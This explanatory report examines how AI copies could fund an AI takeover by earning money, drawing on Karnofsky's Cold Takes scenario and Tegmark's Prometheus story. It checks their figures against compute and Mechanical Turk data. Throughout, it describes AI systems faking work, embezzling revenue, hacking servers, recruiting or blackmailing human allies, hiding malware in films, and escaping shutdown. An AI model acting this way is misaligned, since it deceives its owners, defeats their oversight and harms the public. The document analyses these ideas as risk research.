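# Honest paid work by AI copies as starting capital in AI takeover arguments

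## Why takeover arguments need starting money, and what counts as earning it honestly

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. People who argue that one could happen try to show which abilities the systems would need, what steps they could take, and why humans would fail to stop them. These arguments nearly always begin with software that has no body, bank account or property, and that runs on a machine somebody else owns and can switch off. To get from there to control of the world, the AI has to acquire resources. Its starting capital is the first money or computing power that it controls and can use to get more.

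In two of the best-known accounts, the starting capital comes from work. In a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity if enough of them ran at once and cooperated. In his account, hundreds of millions of them could do human-level work and use the proceeds to buy or rent hardware to run more.

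The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a short story, reprinted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, about a secret team whose AI makes its first millions from crowdwork (small online tasks paid by the piece). The team reinvests the money, builds a media empire and ends up running the planet. Because the humans hold the money and the power throughout, the story is more about a company using an AI to take over than about an AI taking over.

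Karnofsky prefers the word "defeat" to "takeover", by which he literally means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He does not count subtle manipulation. Policy documents tend to use "loss of control". In the International AI Safety Report 2026, as the law-firm blog Inside Privacy summarises it, that phrase covers AI systems operating outside anyone's control. This is a much broader category, since it would include a runaway program that only pays its own server bills and has not taken over anything. According to Computer Weekly, the report judged in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet bring about loss of control, and that there was not enough evidence to determine when or how they might. Models have improved a good deal since then.

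Starting capital bears on whether an AI could take over. Karnofsky sets aside the separate dispute about why it would want to. He asks readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then considers whether they would succeed.

### What the money is for

The first expense is computing. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study the prospect of AI agents (systems that act through software tools as well as answering questions) that pay their own running costs. They divide these costs into the model's own computation, outside tools and services, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. Today a human operator normally pays for all of these and supplies the agent's accounts. The operator can easily stop the agent by ending its process or revoking its passwords.

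An agent with its own income no longer depends on the operator's budget, but it still depends on a particular machine. Qu and colleagues point out that shutting down that machine stops the agent, however much money it has. To avoid this, the agent would have to rent machines in several places and start new instances faster than people could shut them down, which costs more money.

An AI would also need money to pay people, because software cannot do physical tasks and has trouble signing a lease. Takeover accounts therefore include human allies who hold property, sign contracts or act for an AI, knowingly or not. Karnofsky imagines allies renting servers and acquiring land for an "AI headquarters", which the authorities would struggle to recognise as a danger because humans would own it on paper. AI agents can already hire people for ordinary physical tasks through RentAHuman, a platform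 that Qu and colleagues mention.

Equipment comes later and costs far more. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems build factories, robots and military hardware. In Tegmark's, the team builds data centres around the world. No plausible first income would cover any of this, so the starting capital has to grow.

An AI could come by its first money in several ways:

- Theft: it breaks into an account and takes the money, or breaks into servers and saves the rent.
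- Fraud: it takes payment for something that it never delivers or that does not exist.
- Gifts: a person sends it money and asks for nothing back.
- An allocation from its owner: the company or person running it hands it a budget, an account or a block of computing time.
- Earning: it sells work, products or investment skill, and keeps the proceeds.

AI systems today ordinarily get their resources from their owners, which could make other sources of starting capital unnecessary. In the scenario Karnofsky treats as the default, companies run enormous numbers of AI systems because doing so is profitable. The systems could then fake useful work while using the company's servers for their own ends, and they would have little need to earn money first. Starting capital matters much more in Karnofsky's other scenario, where people restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers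 and a single escaped system has to finance its own growth.

### Copies, and why running one is cheap

A copy is one running instance of an AI model, and many copies of the same trained model can run at once. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines an agent in nearly the same way, as one continuously running session of a model. A copy that runs around the clock works 168 hours a week, slightly more than four full-time employees combined, although hours don't measure the quality of the work.

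To train a model, computers process a vast amount of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well. Running the model means using those numbers to do a job, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which Microsoft spent a fortune developing but which users can run for almost nothing.

Developing a model costs far more than running it on a task. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. About $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of released models, and the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. The research group Epoch AI considered a debugging job that takes a software engineer an hour and costs $50 to $100 in pay. OpenAI's GPT-5 needed between 100,000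 and a million tokens (fragments of words) for tasks of that length, which cost $1 to $10 at October 2025 prices.

At those prices, the $500 million would have bought between 50 million and 500 million such jobs. The comparison is loose, since the two figures concern different models and the second is what OpenAI charged, which may differ from its own costs. But only a very large error would close the gap between the two figures.

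Running costs are also falling. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, measured across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. If debugging costs fell at the same rate, the job that cost $1 to $10 in October 2025 cost roughly 8 to 77 cents a year later.

The gap matters to takeover arguments because the developer has already paid the billions that training cost. A copy that sets out to support itself only has to cover its own running costs, and anything it earns above them is profit.

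A single copy is cheap to run, but an argument that needs hundreds of millions of copies has to explain how the AI would pay to run them all. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research, which includes training, and serving about a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

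### Four questions inside the word "honest"

Here, honest earning means income from a service or product that the customer wanted and received, as opposed to theft, fraud or extortion. This definition is deliberately minimal. In everyday speech, an honest worker does more than provide what the customer wanted, and the AI systems in the earning stories vary widely in how much more they do.

In an invented case, an AI copy registers on a freelance site as Marta Reis, a translator in Porto. A furniture maker pays $90 to have an assembly manual translated into Portuguese, and the copy delivers a good translation on time.

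The service was delivered, so the $90 was earned honestly by the definition above. The income from crowdwork in Tegmark's story also qualifies, because the AI could do about half of the task categories on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace acceptably, and customers got the transcriptions and image labels they had paid for. The test is harder to pass when the worker's identity is part of the product. A psychologist who pays people to fill in a questionnaire wants answers from people. A machine's answers under a human name are worthless for that purpose, however fluent, and the income from them is fraudulent.

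One test of honest earning is whether the customer knew who did the work. Marta Reis fails this test because the furniture maker did not know. Tegmark's team also fails, because it had opened thousands of Mechanical Turk accounts in the names of fictitious people months in advance. Sometimes the person deceived is a supplier. Karnofsky notes in Cold Takes that AI systems might rent server time by impersonating a customer, since nobody has to turn up in person. Translators don't need to lie about who does the work, and many firms openly sell machine translation. But an AI working for itself would have a particular motive to lie, because a bank or work platform may demand proof of legal identity before it pays anyone.

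Whether money is earned honestly depends partly on whether the worker had a right to the hardware and the pay. The furniture maker cannot tell whether the copy ran on a server that its owner had rented for the job or on one that it had broken into. In Karnofsky's scenario of the single escaped system, the AI first hacks enough servers to run a few copies and then starts making money. Even if the work were impeccable, all of it would run on stolen computing power. An AI could therefore both steal and earn, by stealing its first machine and earning everything after that.

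Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, observes that current agents cannot receive payments directly, cannot hold assets and have no independent legal identity. Qu and colleagues likewise note that courts look to developers and operators when software does harm, because the law does not recognise the software as an actor. If this test is applied strictly, no AI working on its own account can pass it today, however well it behaves.

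An AI can control money, because whoever holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend from it, with or without a legal name. The definition of starting capital is therefore based on control. The billions that AI companies earn by selling their models' work belong to the companies, and any of that money counts as an AI's starting capital only if an AI gets to decide how to spend it. Qu and colleagues describe an intermediate case, a shared wallet that an agent's copies pay into and draw on but that the developer can empty at any time.

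Whether money is earned honestly may depend on whether the earner discloses its purpose. The furniture maker never asked what Marta Reis would do with $90, and few human freelancers would volunteer it, so silence about this is normal. Tegmark's team does much more than stay silent. It sets up shell companies, invents film producers in remote towns to explain where its cartoons come from, and lets its data centre staff believe that they run an ordinary cloud business. Karnofsky's escaped system might look to outsiders like people renting servers for quantitative finance.

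The last question, what the copy plans to do with the money, matters most for a takeover, though customers care about it least. A copy that sold translations without hiding what it was, on properly rented hardware and with its owner's consent, would still be dangerous if it were saving up to overthrow anyone. A copy that translated under a pseudonym and spent its fees on next month's server bill would be much less worrying, despite its dishonesty.

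Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise revenue may drift from lawful work into illicit work, such as spam or phishing, if it discovers that this pays better, even though nobody intended it to. They expect alignment training, which aims to give a model its own legal and ethical constraints, to make such drift less likely but not to rule it out.

It remains open whether earning is a more plausible source of starting capital than stealing, and whether people would notice it more easily. The two questions can have different answers. A thief may need to succeed only once, but the victim has good reason to call the police, while the furniture maker received a good manual and has nothing to complain about. But a copy living on $90 jobs needs a great many customers, and any platform or bank that handles the payments may ask who Marta Reis is.

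## Karnofsky's argument from many working copies

Many earlier takeover arguments began with an AI far more intelligent than any person. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers" that could, among other things, quickly make itself or its human allies very rich. Karnofsky thinks an AI could defeat humanity without such powers. In Cold Takes, he assumes a system of roughly human ability that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Its advantage over people is that so many copies can run at once.

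The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Around 2036, a developer trains an AI that can do any remote job.
2. Training takes far more computation than running, so the computing power that trained the AI can run several hundred million copies of it for a year.
3. The copies do paid work, and the proceeds buy or rent hardware for more copies. Other copies research how to run more AIs on the same hardware. The population reaches billions.
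4. The copies coordinate, find somewhere to run where people cannot switch them off, and gather enough resources to overpower everyone else.

Karnofsky's argument does not involve earned money until its third step. The first few hundred million copies run on computing power the developer already has, so their starting capital, in this report's terms, is an allocation from their owner.

### Dividing the cost of training by the cost of running

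Karnofsky works out the size of the first population in a footnote. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that neural networks perform in enormous numbers. Karnofsky assumes that the AI takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run:

10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years of work. The developer could run 317 million copies for a year each, or 3.8 billion for a month.

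Karnofsky says that several hundred million copies would be over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and over 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves. They would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion. These headcounts understate the labour available because copies could run around the clock. At that rate, 317 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

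Both inputs are guesses about a machine that did not exist in 2022, and a tenfold change in either changes the answer tenfold. The table shows how many copies could run for a year.

| Operations per second to run one copy | 10^29 operations to train | 10^30 operations to train | 10^31 operations to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 317 million | 3.2 billion | 32 billion |
| 10^14 | 32 million | 317 million | 3.2 billion |
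| 10^15 | 3.2 million | 32 million | 317 million |

The combinations in the corners of the table are less likely than they look, because the inputs tend to move together. A bigger model costs more to run but also needs more training data, so its training cost grows faster than its running cost. This is why Karnofsky can say that more expensive, later AI would mean a larger population of copies.

Chips also usually work less efficiently when running a model than when training it, and the division doesn't account for this. Epoch AI assumed that the chips running OpenAI's models in 2025 achieved only 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed. Correcting for the difference would lower the count, though probably by less than a factor of ten.

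### How the forecast behind the numbers has fared

Karnofsky adapted both inputs from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky helped to run. Cotra wanted to know when AI would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In her method, called "biological anchors", she used quantities in nature, such as the computation that a human brain performs, to guess how much computation it would take to train such an AI. She then projected how much computation developers could afford each year, and how far better algorithms would reduce the amount they needed. The forecast date is when developers can first afford enough computation, and Cotra's central estimate was around 2050.

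That now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) checks the inputs against five years of data and finds that Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year but which turned out to be about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, an easier problem for which researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, and had then adjusted its rate of progress downwards. She said at the time that she had researched this part of the model least. When John Crox put measured values into a later version of the model in 2025, it gave a date of about 2030.

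The correction makes Karnofsky's scenario more urgent but doesn't obviously increase the number of copies. Better algorithms let a developer reach human-level AI with fewer operations, and therefore with less hardware to reuse afterwards. If training took only 10^28 operations and running a copy still took 10^14 per second, the same division would give 3.2 million copies. To get back to hundreds of millions, the computation needed to run a copy would have to fall about as fast as the computation needed for training. Roodman's 13-fold yearly drop in the price of a given level of performance suggests that the first has been falling quickly, but the ratio between the two won't necessarily stay where Karnofsky put it.

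Karnofsky never treated the model as precise. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, he called it the best available method for making a best guess. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard and defended the model as a way to set rough limits on when the AI will arrive. This defence works less well for the number of copies, because limits on the arrival date do little to narrow how many will run.

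### How many copies real hardware could run

It is now possible to estimate the number of copies from actual chips and models. In October 2025, Epoch AI asked how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on the hardware it used to run its models. It estimated that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day and divided this by the number of tokens that a human working day is worth, in two different ways:

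- A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, which makes 240,000 tokens in eight hours. This gives 80 million workers.
- At the rate GPT-5 used tokens on hour-long software tasks, a working day's worth would take 800,000 to 8 million. This gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combined the two into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It also tried the older method of dividing the computing power by that of a human brain, at 10^15 operations per second, and got only about 100,000. With Karnofsky's 10^14, the same division gives about 1.2 million. For the same machines, three defensible assumptions about the computing power each copy needs therefore give estimates that differ by up to about 70-fold.

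Epoch AI's figures can also be used to check Karnofsky's assumption about how much computation a copy needs. GPT-5 needed perhaps 100 to 600 billion operations per token. On the hour-long software tasks, a copy keeping pace with a person would therefore have used between about 3 trillion and 170 trillion operations per second. Karnofsky's guess, which he derived from brains, is 100 trillion, within this range and towards its upper end.

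More recent estimates cover the whole industry. Li and Bye projected how much high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component of AI chips, manufacturers would ship from 2025 through 2027. They converted this into a number of chips and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can serve at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that 33 to 171 million agents could run simultaneously on the best models. If they never stopped, they would work as many hours per week as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

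No single company owns all those chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If their share stayed the same, the three could run between 7 and 51 million of the top-tier agents. But Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that the capacity to run agents had grown much faster than raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold.

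Forecasts for a single leading developer have landed in a similar region:

- AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, has one company running about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. That amounts to 50 million at human speed, on 6% of the company's computing power.
- Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), makes the same move as Karnofsky. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.
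- *Counting AGIs* (2024), which collects earlier estimates, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's guess of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies therefore looks reasonable in scale, and the hardware to run them may arrive well before 2036. But these figures are counts of running sessions, and Karnofsky assumes that each one can do any remote job. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that the 7 million digital workers it estimated could not replace 7 million employees, because the estimate covered only tasks that AI could already do.

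### From copies to a "virtual economy"

Karnofsky says much less about how a large workforce would become a large fortune. He says each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist, a software engineer or a quantitative trader (someone who trades using mathematical models). A huge population of such copies could end up with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. He admits it is hard to say how fast they could make money, but thinks it quite possible that they would gain huge resources quickly.

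The footnotes don't give a dollar figure for what a copy earns or costs. The claim requires each copy to produce roughly as much as 16 average people, because there are about 16 working-age people for each of the 317 million copies. Working around the clock would make each copy about four times as productive, and higher skill would have to provide another factor of four. That isn't absurd for copies with the abilities of software engineers, if pay holds up when hundreds of millions of them look for work at once. The population could also grow first, but then the copies' income would have to pay for the growth.

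Karnofsky doesn't say whether the copies would earn their money mostly by selling to people and firms or mostly by trading with each other. If they mostly sell to people and firms, human demand limits what they can earn. If they mostly trade with each other, their economy could grow without human customers, but they would still have to obtain chips, electricity and land from people who want to be paid. Li and Bye face the same uncertainty about demand for the AI industry. If AI companies' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Selling a fifth of the projected computing capacity at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion, but Li and Bye do not know whether there will be buyers for that much work.

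Karnofsky's other source of growth, research into running more copies on the same hardware, needs no customers, but it may have its own limits. In a July 2026 report that Epoch AI summarises, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results might hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

Karnofsky answers the common objection that AI systems without bodies can't be dangerous. His answer is a good one when it comes to earning money, since research and trading need no body. He compares the copies to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who can act on Earth only through the internet. They could earn a great deal here, though they would need somebody on Earth to open a bank account.

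### When AI is everywhere

In an appendix, Karnofsky describes how the copies might escape shutdown. The role of money depends on which of two worlds they are in. In the first, which he expects by default, the developer runs huge numbers of copies for profit. Some improve the developer's computing efficiency, and others develop trading strategies and new technologies for it to sell. AI then spreads through the rest of the economy. Nearly all the systems behave well while they wait for an opportunity to overthrow humanity. A few get caught stealing or lying, but nobody stops using AI because of it.

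These copies earn enormous sums, but all of the money belongs to their owners, so the copies have to divert it to control any of it. Karnofsky suggests that copies could exploit security holes in the company's servers, fake profitable work and send money to outside accounts. They could also recruit human allies, give them valuable inventions and instructions for getting rich, and ask them to rent servers and buy property.

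If the company's own copies developed the trading strategy on company time, the strategy belonged to the company, and the allies' business started with stolen property even if they then ran it respectably. Some allies might not need paying. Karnofsky mentions blackmail and sincere promises that the AI systems will treat their helpers better once they are in charge.

The answers to the four questions about honesty differ before and after the diversion. Customers who buy from an AI company normally know that an AI does the work, and the company is entitled to both the hardware and the revenue, so the sale itself is legitimate. A copy commits embezzlement when it wires some of that revenue elsewhere. The copies hide their purpose from their owners throughout, and by assumption they plan to use the money against humanity.

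Many companies and governments would own AI systems in this world, which might keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that if the systems coordinate against humans, the outcome depends on each side's total resources. This is right, but it means the copies' earnings can be counted together only if the copies coordinate. Otherwise, copies at rival companies are competitors, and each one's earnings strengthen an owner who wants to beat the others.

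Once the copies control a headquarters, earning money in ordinary ways becomes useful again, because the money can buy more property, computing power and factories. Karnofsky thinks AI systems might sign some of the contracts for these purchases themselves and pay from a bank account or in cryptocurrency. He concedes that people would notice the headquarters accumulating resources, but expects the scale of the threat to stay unclear until attacking it would cause serious losses.

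### When AI is scarce

In the second world, people have deliberately limited human-level AI to a tiny part of the available computing power. Karnofsky considers this more dangerous in many ways, and describes it with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." Hardly any of the many computers for rent run human-level AI, and anyone who rents enough of them can create a large workforce. An escaped AI would face little competition for server space, and presumably little for customers.

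In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI hacks enough servers to run its first few copies, then recruits some human allies. Only after that does it start earning money, perhaps through quantitative finance. The income pays for more servers until the allies are running a huge number of copies. Going from three copies to 300 million takes about 27 doublings. Karnofsky doesn't estimate how long each doubling would take or what it would cost.

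The answers on honesty are almost the reverse of those in the first world. The AI has no right to its first machines, but as it grows it starts paying rent for its servers. The rental company gets its money, although it may be mistaken about who the tenant is. People who trade with the AI on an exchange get the trades they agreed to and seldom ask who is on the other side. The profits legally belong to the allies whose names are on the accounts, even if the AI decides how to spend them. The AI's purpose is again hidden, and its plan is the same as in the first world.

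### How much depends on honest earning

In the first world, very little of the danger Karnofsky describes depends on copies earning money for themselves. The companies would create the hundreds of millions of copies anyway, because the work is profitable, and the copies would need only enough diverted money or human help to secure a base. Honest work matters mainly because it gives people a reason to keep building and running AI systems.

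Earning matters much more in the second world, where theft provides only the first few machines and income has to pay for almost all later growth. The AI could keep hacking instead, but Karnofsky doesn't compare the two. The missing figures for pay, costs and speed matter most in this world, because the population stops growing if a copy cannot cover its own rent.

Deployment in late 2026 looks much more like the first world. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults that Epoch AI published with Ipsos in August, one in five said AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. An AI that escaped today and tried to support itself would have to compete for customers with millions of copies that companies already rent out legally at falling prices.

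## Tegmark's story of a company that starts with crowdwork

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) gives fictional figures for what a working AI copy earns, what it costs and how fast the proceeds can grow, none of which Karnofsky provides. In the story that opens the book, a secret group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, builds an AI called Prometheus that is best at programming other AI systems. The team switches it on at nine on a Friday morning. Prometheus redesigns itself throughout the day, and by nightfall version 10 can do about half of the task categories on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) acceptably well.

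### From transcription to world government

Prometheus writes a small program for each category of task instead of doing the tasks itself. Each program can do only that kind of task. The team runs these programs on servers it rents from Amazon's cloud business, and collects over $2 from MTurk for every dollar of rent. In the text that Nautilus reprinted, customers typically pay after about eight hours and the team immediately spends the money on more servers, so its money doubles every eight hours. By Sunday, income has levelled off near $1 million a day, because MTurk is running out of tasks and the team does not want to attract attention.

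The team then looks for a way to make more money. It considers the stock market, but new rules on derivatives limit what it could do there, and it expects to make more from its own products. Computer games look best. The team estimates that Prometheus could make a hit game in 24 hours with $1 million of computing and sell $250 million worth in a week. With more games, earnings would soon reach $10 billion. A security specialist talks her colleagues out of selling games because a game needs full access to the player's computer, so Prometheus could use one to escape onto the internet. The same worry rules out most other software.

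Films are safer because people can see what is in them by watching. Prometheus makes its first animated film on Sunday, using most of that day's MTurk profit, and the team opens a streaming site the following Friday. The first episode of each series is free and the others cost 49 cents each. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month of the launch and more than $100 million a day after three months.

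This money pays for data centres around the world, and for scientists and engineers who turn Prometheus's ideas into working technology. Within two years, the team has the best computer hardware ever made. It secretly owns technology firms in many countries, and spends part of their profits on community jobs and donations to local politicians. It also runs ad-free news channels at a deliberate loss, first to win people's trust and then to change their politics. Parties that share the team's platform win election after election, and an alliance of its companies gradually takes over the work of governments.

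Tegmark explains the elections with another calculation. The poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4% of the world's income, so the companies could win those people over by sharing a modest part of their profits.

### Checking the sums

Tegmark's growth rates are consistent. Doubling every eight hours is about 9% an hour, as he says, and multiplies the money by eight each day. The figures for the games plan are also consistent. Eight doublings turn $1 million into $256 million, and over eight days that is about 3% an hour.

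Tegmark doesn't say how much the team spends on its first servers, but his other numbers imply it. There are three payment cycles a day, and each dollar spent brings in a dollar of profit. A profit of $1 million a day therefore needs a stake of about $333,000 in each cycle. Friday night to Sunday morning is about 36 hours, enough for 4.5 doublings:

$333,000 ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ $15,000

A few well-paid researchers could put that on their credit cards. A much smaller sum would also work because the growth is so fast. Starting with $100, the team would reach the same income in just under four days.

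The result depends far more on how quickly customers pay. They had 30 days to approve or reject finished work before the platform approved it automatically, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). The 4.5 doublings would take nearly two weeks instead of a weekend if customers typically took three days, and four and a half months if they all used the full 30 days.

Growth slows sharply once the team leaves MTurk. Daily income goes from $1 million to $10 million in about five weeks, doubling roughly every ten days, and then takes about two months to reach $100 million, doubling about every 18 days. At 49 cents an episode, $100 million a day means viewers buy over 200 million episodes daily, and more if many get the discount for a whole series.

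### How big MTurk was

Research can test the ceiling of $1 million a day more directly than the story's other numbers. Amazon advertised more than 500,000 workers, but most of them seldom worked. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, estimated the actual number with a method that ecologists use to count animals. An ecologist catches some animals, marks and releases them, and counts how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If few do, the population must be large.

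Difallah and colleagues estimated the number of MTurk workers using a survey that paid five cents. They posted one every 15 minutes for 28 months, and 39,461 different people answered. When they assumed that all workers were equally likely to respond, they estimated that there were about 12,000. But some people responded repeatedly while many responded only once, so this estimate was too low. After correcting for this, they concluded that MTurk had at least 100,000 to 200,000 workers, of whom about 2,450 were available at any given time.

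That last figure is rough because it comes from the share of workers who answered the survey in an average month. Ipeirotis also gives a wider estimate of 2,000 to 5,000 workers at any moment, reported in NYU Stern's *Professor Panos Ipeirotis' research on Mechanical Turk is included in an excerpt*.

Pay on Mechanical Turk was low. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) collected records of 3.8 million tasks from 2,676 workers, using a browser plugin that timed their work. The workers averaged $3.13 an hour, with a median of $1.77, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. They spent much of their time unpaid, looking for tasks or doing work that customers rejected or that they never submitted. Excluding that unpaid time, the average for a piece of work was $6.19 an hour.

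If 2,450 people are working on MTurk at any given moment, day and night, for $3.13 an hour, MTurk workers together earn about $184,000 a day. Amazon didn't publish the real figure, but a World Bank study posted by the Rockefeller Foundation (2015) gives a similar estimate. Industry experts suggested that MTurk and its rival CrowdFlower together took in about $120 million a year, and the study assumes that each took in half. That makes about $164,000 a day for MTurk, including Amazon's fee.

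| Basis of the estimate | Dollars a day |
|---|---|
| Half of $120 million a year | 164,000 |
| 2,450 workers at $3.13 an hour | 184,000 |
| 5,000 workers at $3.13 an hour | 376,000 |
| 5,000 workers at $6.19 an hour | 743,000 |
| The Omega Team's MTurk profit | 1,000,000 |

Even the most generous combination gives less than the story's figure, and the two likelier estimates are five or six times too small. The Omegas' million a day would be more than twice what the world spent on such small tasks, which the World Bank study put at about $150 million a year. Prometheus could do only half of the task categories. If those accounted for half of the spending, the team could have earned less than $100,000 a day, even by taking every task it could do.

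There were also few customers. Pew Research Center counted 294 that posted work during five days in December 2015. They would have had to spend an average of $17,000 each to pay the team $5 million over those days.

An earlier measurement was even lower. In *Analyzing the Amazon Mechanical Turk Marketplace*, Ipeirotis recorded the available tasks every hour from January 2009 to April 2010 and found that workers completed about $1,155 worth on a typical day. He missed tasks that appeared and disappeared between his hourly recordings, and he counted a task only once even if several people had to do it. He expected his totals to be within a factor of ten of the true figures. The average task he recorded paid about eight cents. At that price, earning $1 million a day would require more than 12 million tasks daily, nearly twice as many as he recorded in 16 months.

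Ipeirotis also found that customers posted much less work at weekends and the most on Tuesdays. The Omegas turn to MTurk on a Friday night, so they are looking for tasks at about the worst time of the week.

None of this would ruin the Omegas. At $90,000 a day, they would need about 11 days to pay for a $1 million first film, so the streaming site would open later. They also have a rich company behind them, and they use MTurk mainly to avoid asking its chief financial officer for cash. The size of the market would matter more to an AI with no backers.

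If the team has 5,000 accounts under invented names, each must earn $200 a day to bring in $1 million a day. The average worker in Hara and colleagues' data earned $95.96 in all, over records that typically covered weeks. A person who worked eight hours at the average wage would make about $25. To keep each account's earnings that low, the team would need 40,000 accounts, at least a fifth of the 100,000 to 200,000 workers that Difallah and colleagues estimated. It would also have to get the accounts past Amazon, since Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* had sections on tax information and identity verification for workers inside and outside the US.

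### Who controls the money

People run the whole scheme. The team keeps Prometheus on computers with no internet connection and lets it communicate only by sending messages and documents to a machine the team controls. The team doesn't trust Prometheus to buy advertisements or recruit staff, so people do both.

The team restricts the MTurk programs even more tightly. Each runs inside a simulated computer called Pandora's Box. For a transcription, one audio file goes in and one text file comes out, after which the team's system erases everything in the box and reinstalls the program. The programs can't remember their last job, contact each other, or save money. Karnofsky's copies, by contrast, each have the full abilities of the original and can conspire.

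Prometheus controls no money at this stage, so it has no starting capital of its own. It still has influence, because it gives the team a detailed growth plan in its first week and the team comes to treat it as an oracle. By the end, people still sign for everything, but it is unclear how many of the decisions are their own.

The team sells real goods, so its income is honest by the minimal definition. Viewers like the films so much that the streaming site overtakes Netflix within two months. The four further questions get less flattering answers:

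- The MTurk customers don't know that a machine did the work. Viewers believe that independent producers made the films, and the team avoids realistic simulated actors in case somebody guesses the truth.
- The right to the hardware and pay is mixed. The team pays Amazon its rent, and Prometheus runs on a cluster that belongs to the team's own company, whose chief executive leads the plot. But Amazon pays wages to workers who do not exist.
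- The team conceals its purpose at great expense. Besides inventing film producers, it hires real screenwriters who have never heard of Prometheus, and gives its engineers research reports by imaginary colleagues at other sites. It also pays for disinformation to counter rumours that it has a powerful AI.
- It plans to spend the money on taking over the world. The members believe that this will be good for humanity, and that somebody less idealistic would do it if they didn't.

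Some of the spending is corrupt, since Prometheus advises the team on whom to bribe. A bank or platform that checked only whether customers received what they bought would find nothing wrong.

### When Prometheus works for itself

In chapter 4, Tegmark returns to the story and imagines several ways the AI, Prometheus, could get out. In one, it hides an attack on viewers' computers inside a film. In another, a man called Fred notices a hidden message in a film's end credits and follows the clues to what looks like a prize game. The game pays him over $10,000 in bitcoin, while his computer helps to build a network of hacked machines where Prometheus can run. Prometheus might also fake a hardware fault so that the team takes one of its drives away for testing. Or the team might release it deliberately because they trust its goals.

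Once free, Prometheus runs on the hacked machines and has no money, supercomputer or human helpers. Tegmark notes that it could easily raise starting capital through credit card fraud, but does not need to steal, because it can "earn an honest living on MTurk right away." It earns its first million in a day and moves to a rented cloud-computing centre. Then it makes the games that the Omegas were afraid to release, and these earn the $250 million in a week and the $10 billion that the team had forecast.

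This matches the earning argument much more closely than the opening story does, because the AI controls the money and decides how to spend it. It follows the same order as Karnofsky's escaped system, which hacks its first servers and then earns money.

Prometheus also pays no rent on stolen computers, so it doesn't need starting capital or have to wait for its money to double. How fast it earns depends on how many tasks and accounts it can get. On the more likely estimates of MTurk's size, an AI that took every dollar on the platform would need five or six days to earn its first $1 million, and twice as long if it could do only half of the work. It would also need accounts to work through, which the Omegas had spent months creating.

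The games are honest only in the sense that players get what they paid for. Each copy of a game secretly spends 20% of its processing time on Prometheus's own computing. Prometheus also hires people to speak for its companies, and it simulates almost everyone they meet in job interviews and board meetings. Most of these employees think they work for an ordinary business.

### Reviews, rivals and the end of MTurk

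Leonardo Impett, who reviewed the book in New Left Review, called the opening an "Asimov-esque tale". He complained that Tegmark tells readers more about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work or what role they play in global capitalism, and ignores the practical difficulty of building a superintelligence. In the story, the AI does overcome that difficulty in a single day of self-improvement.

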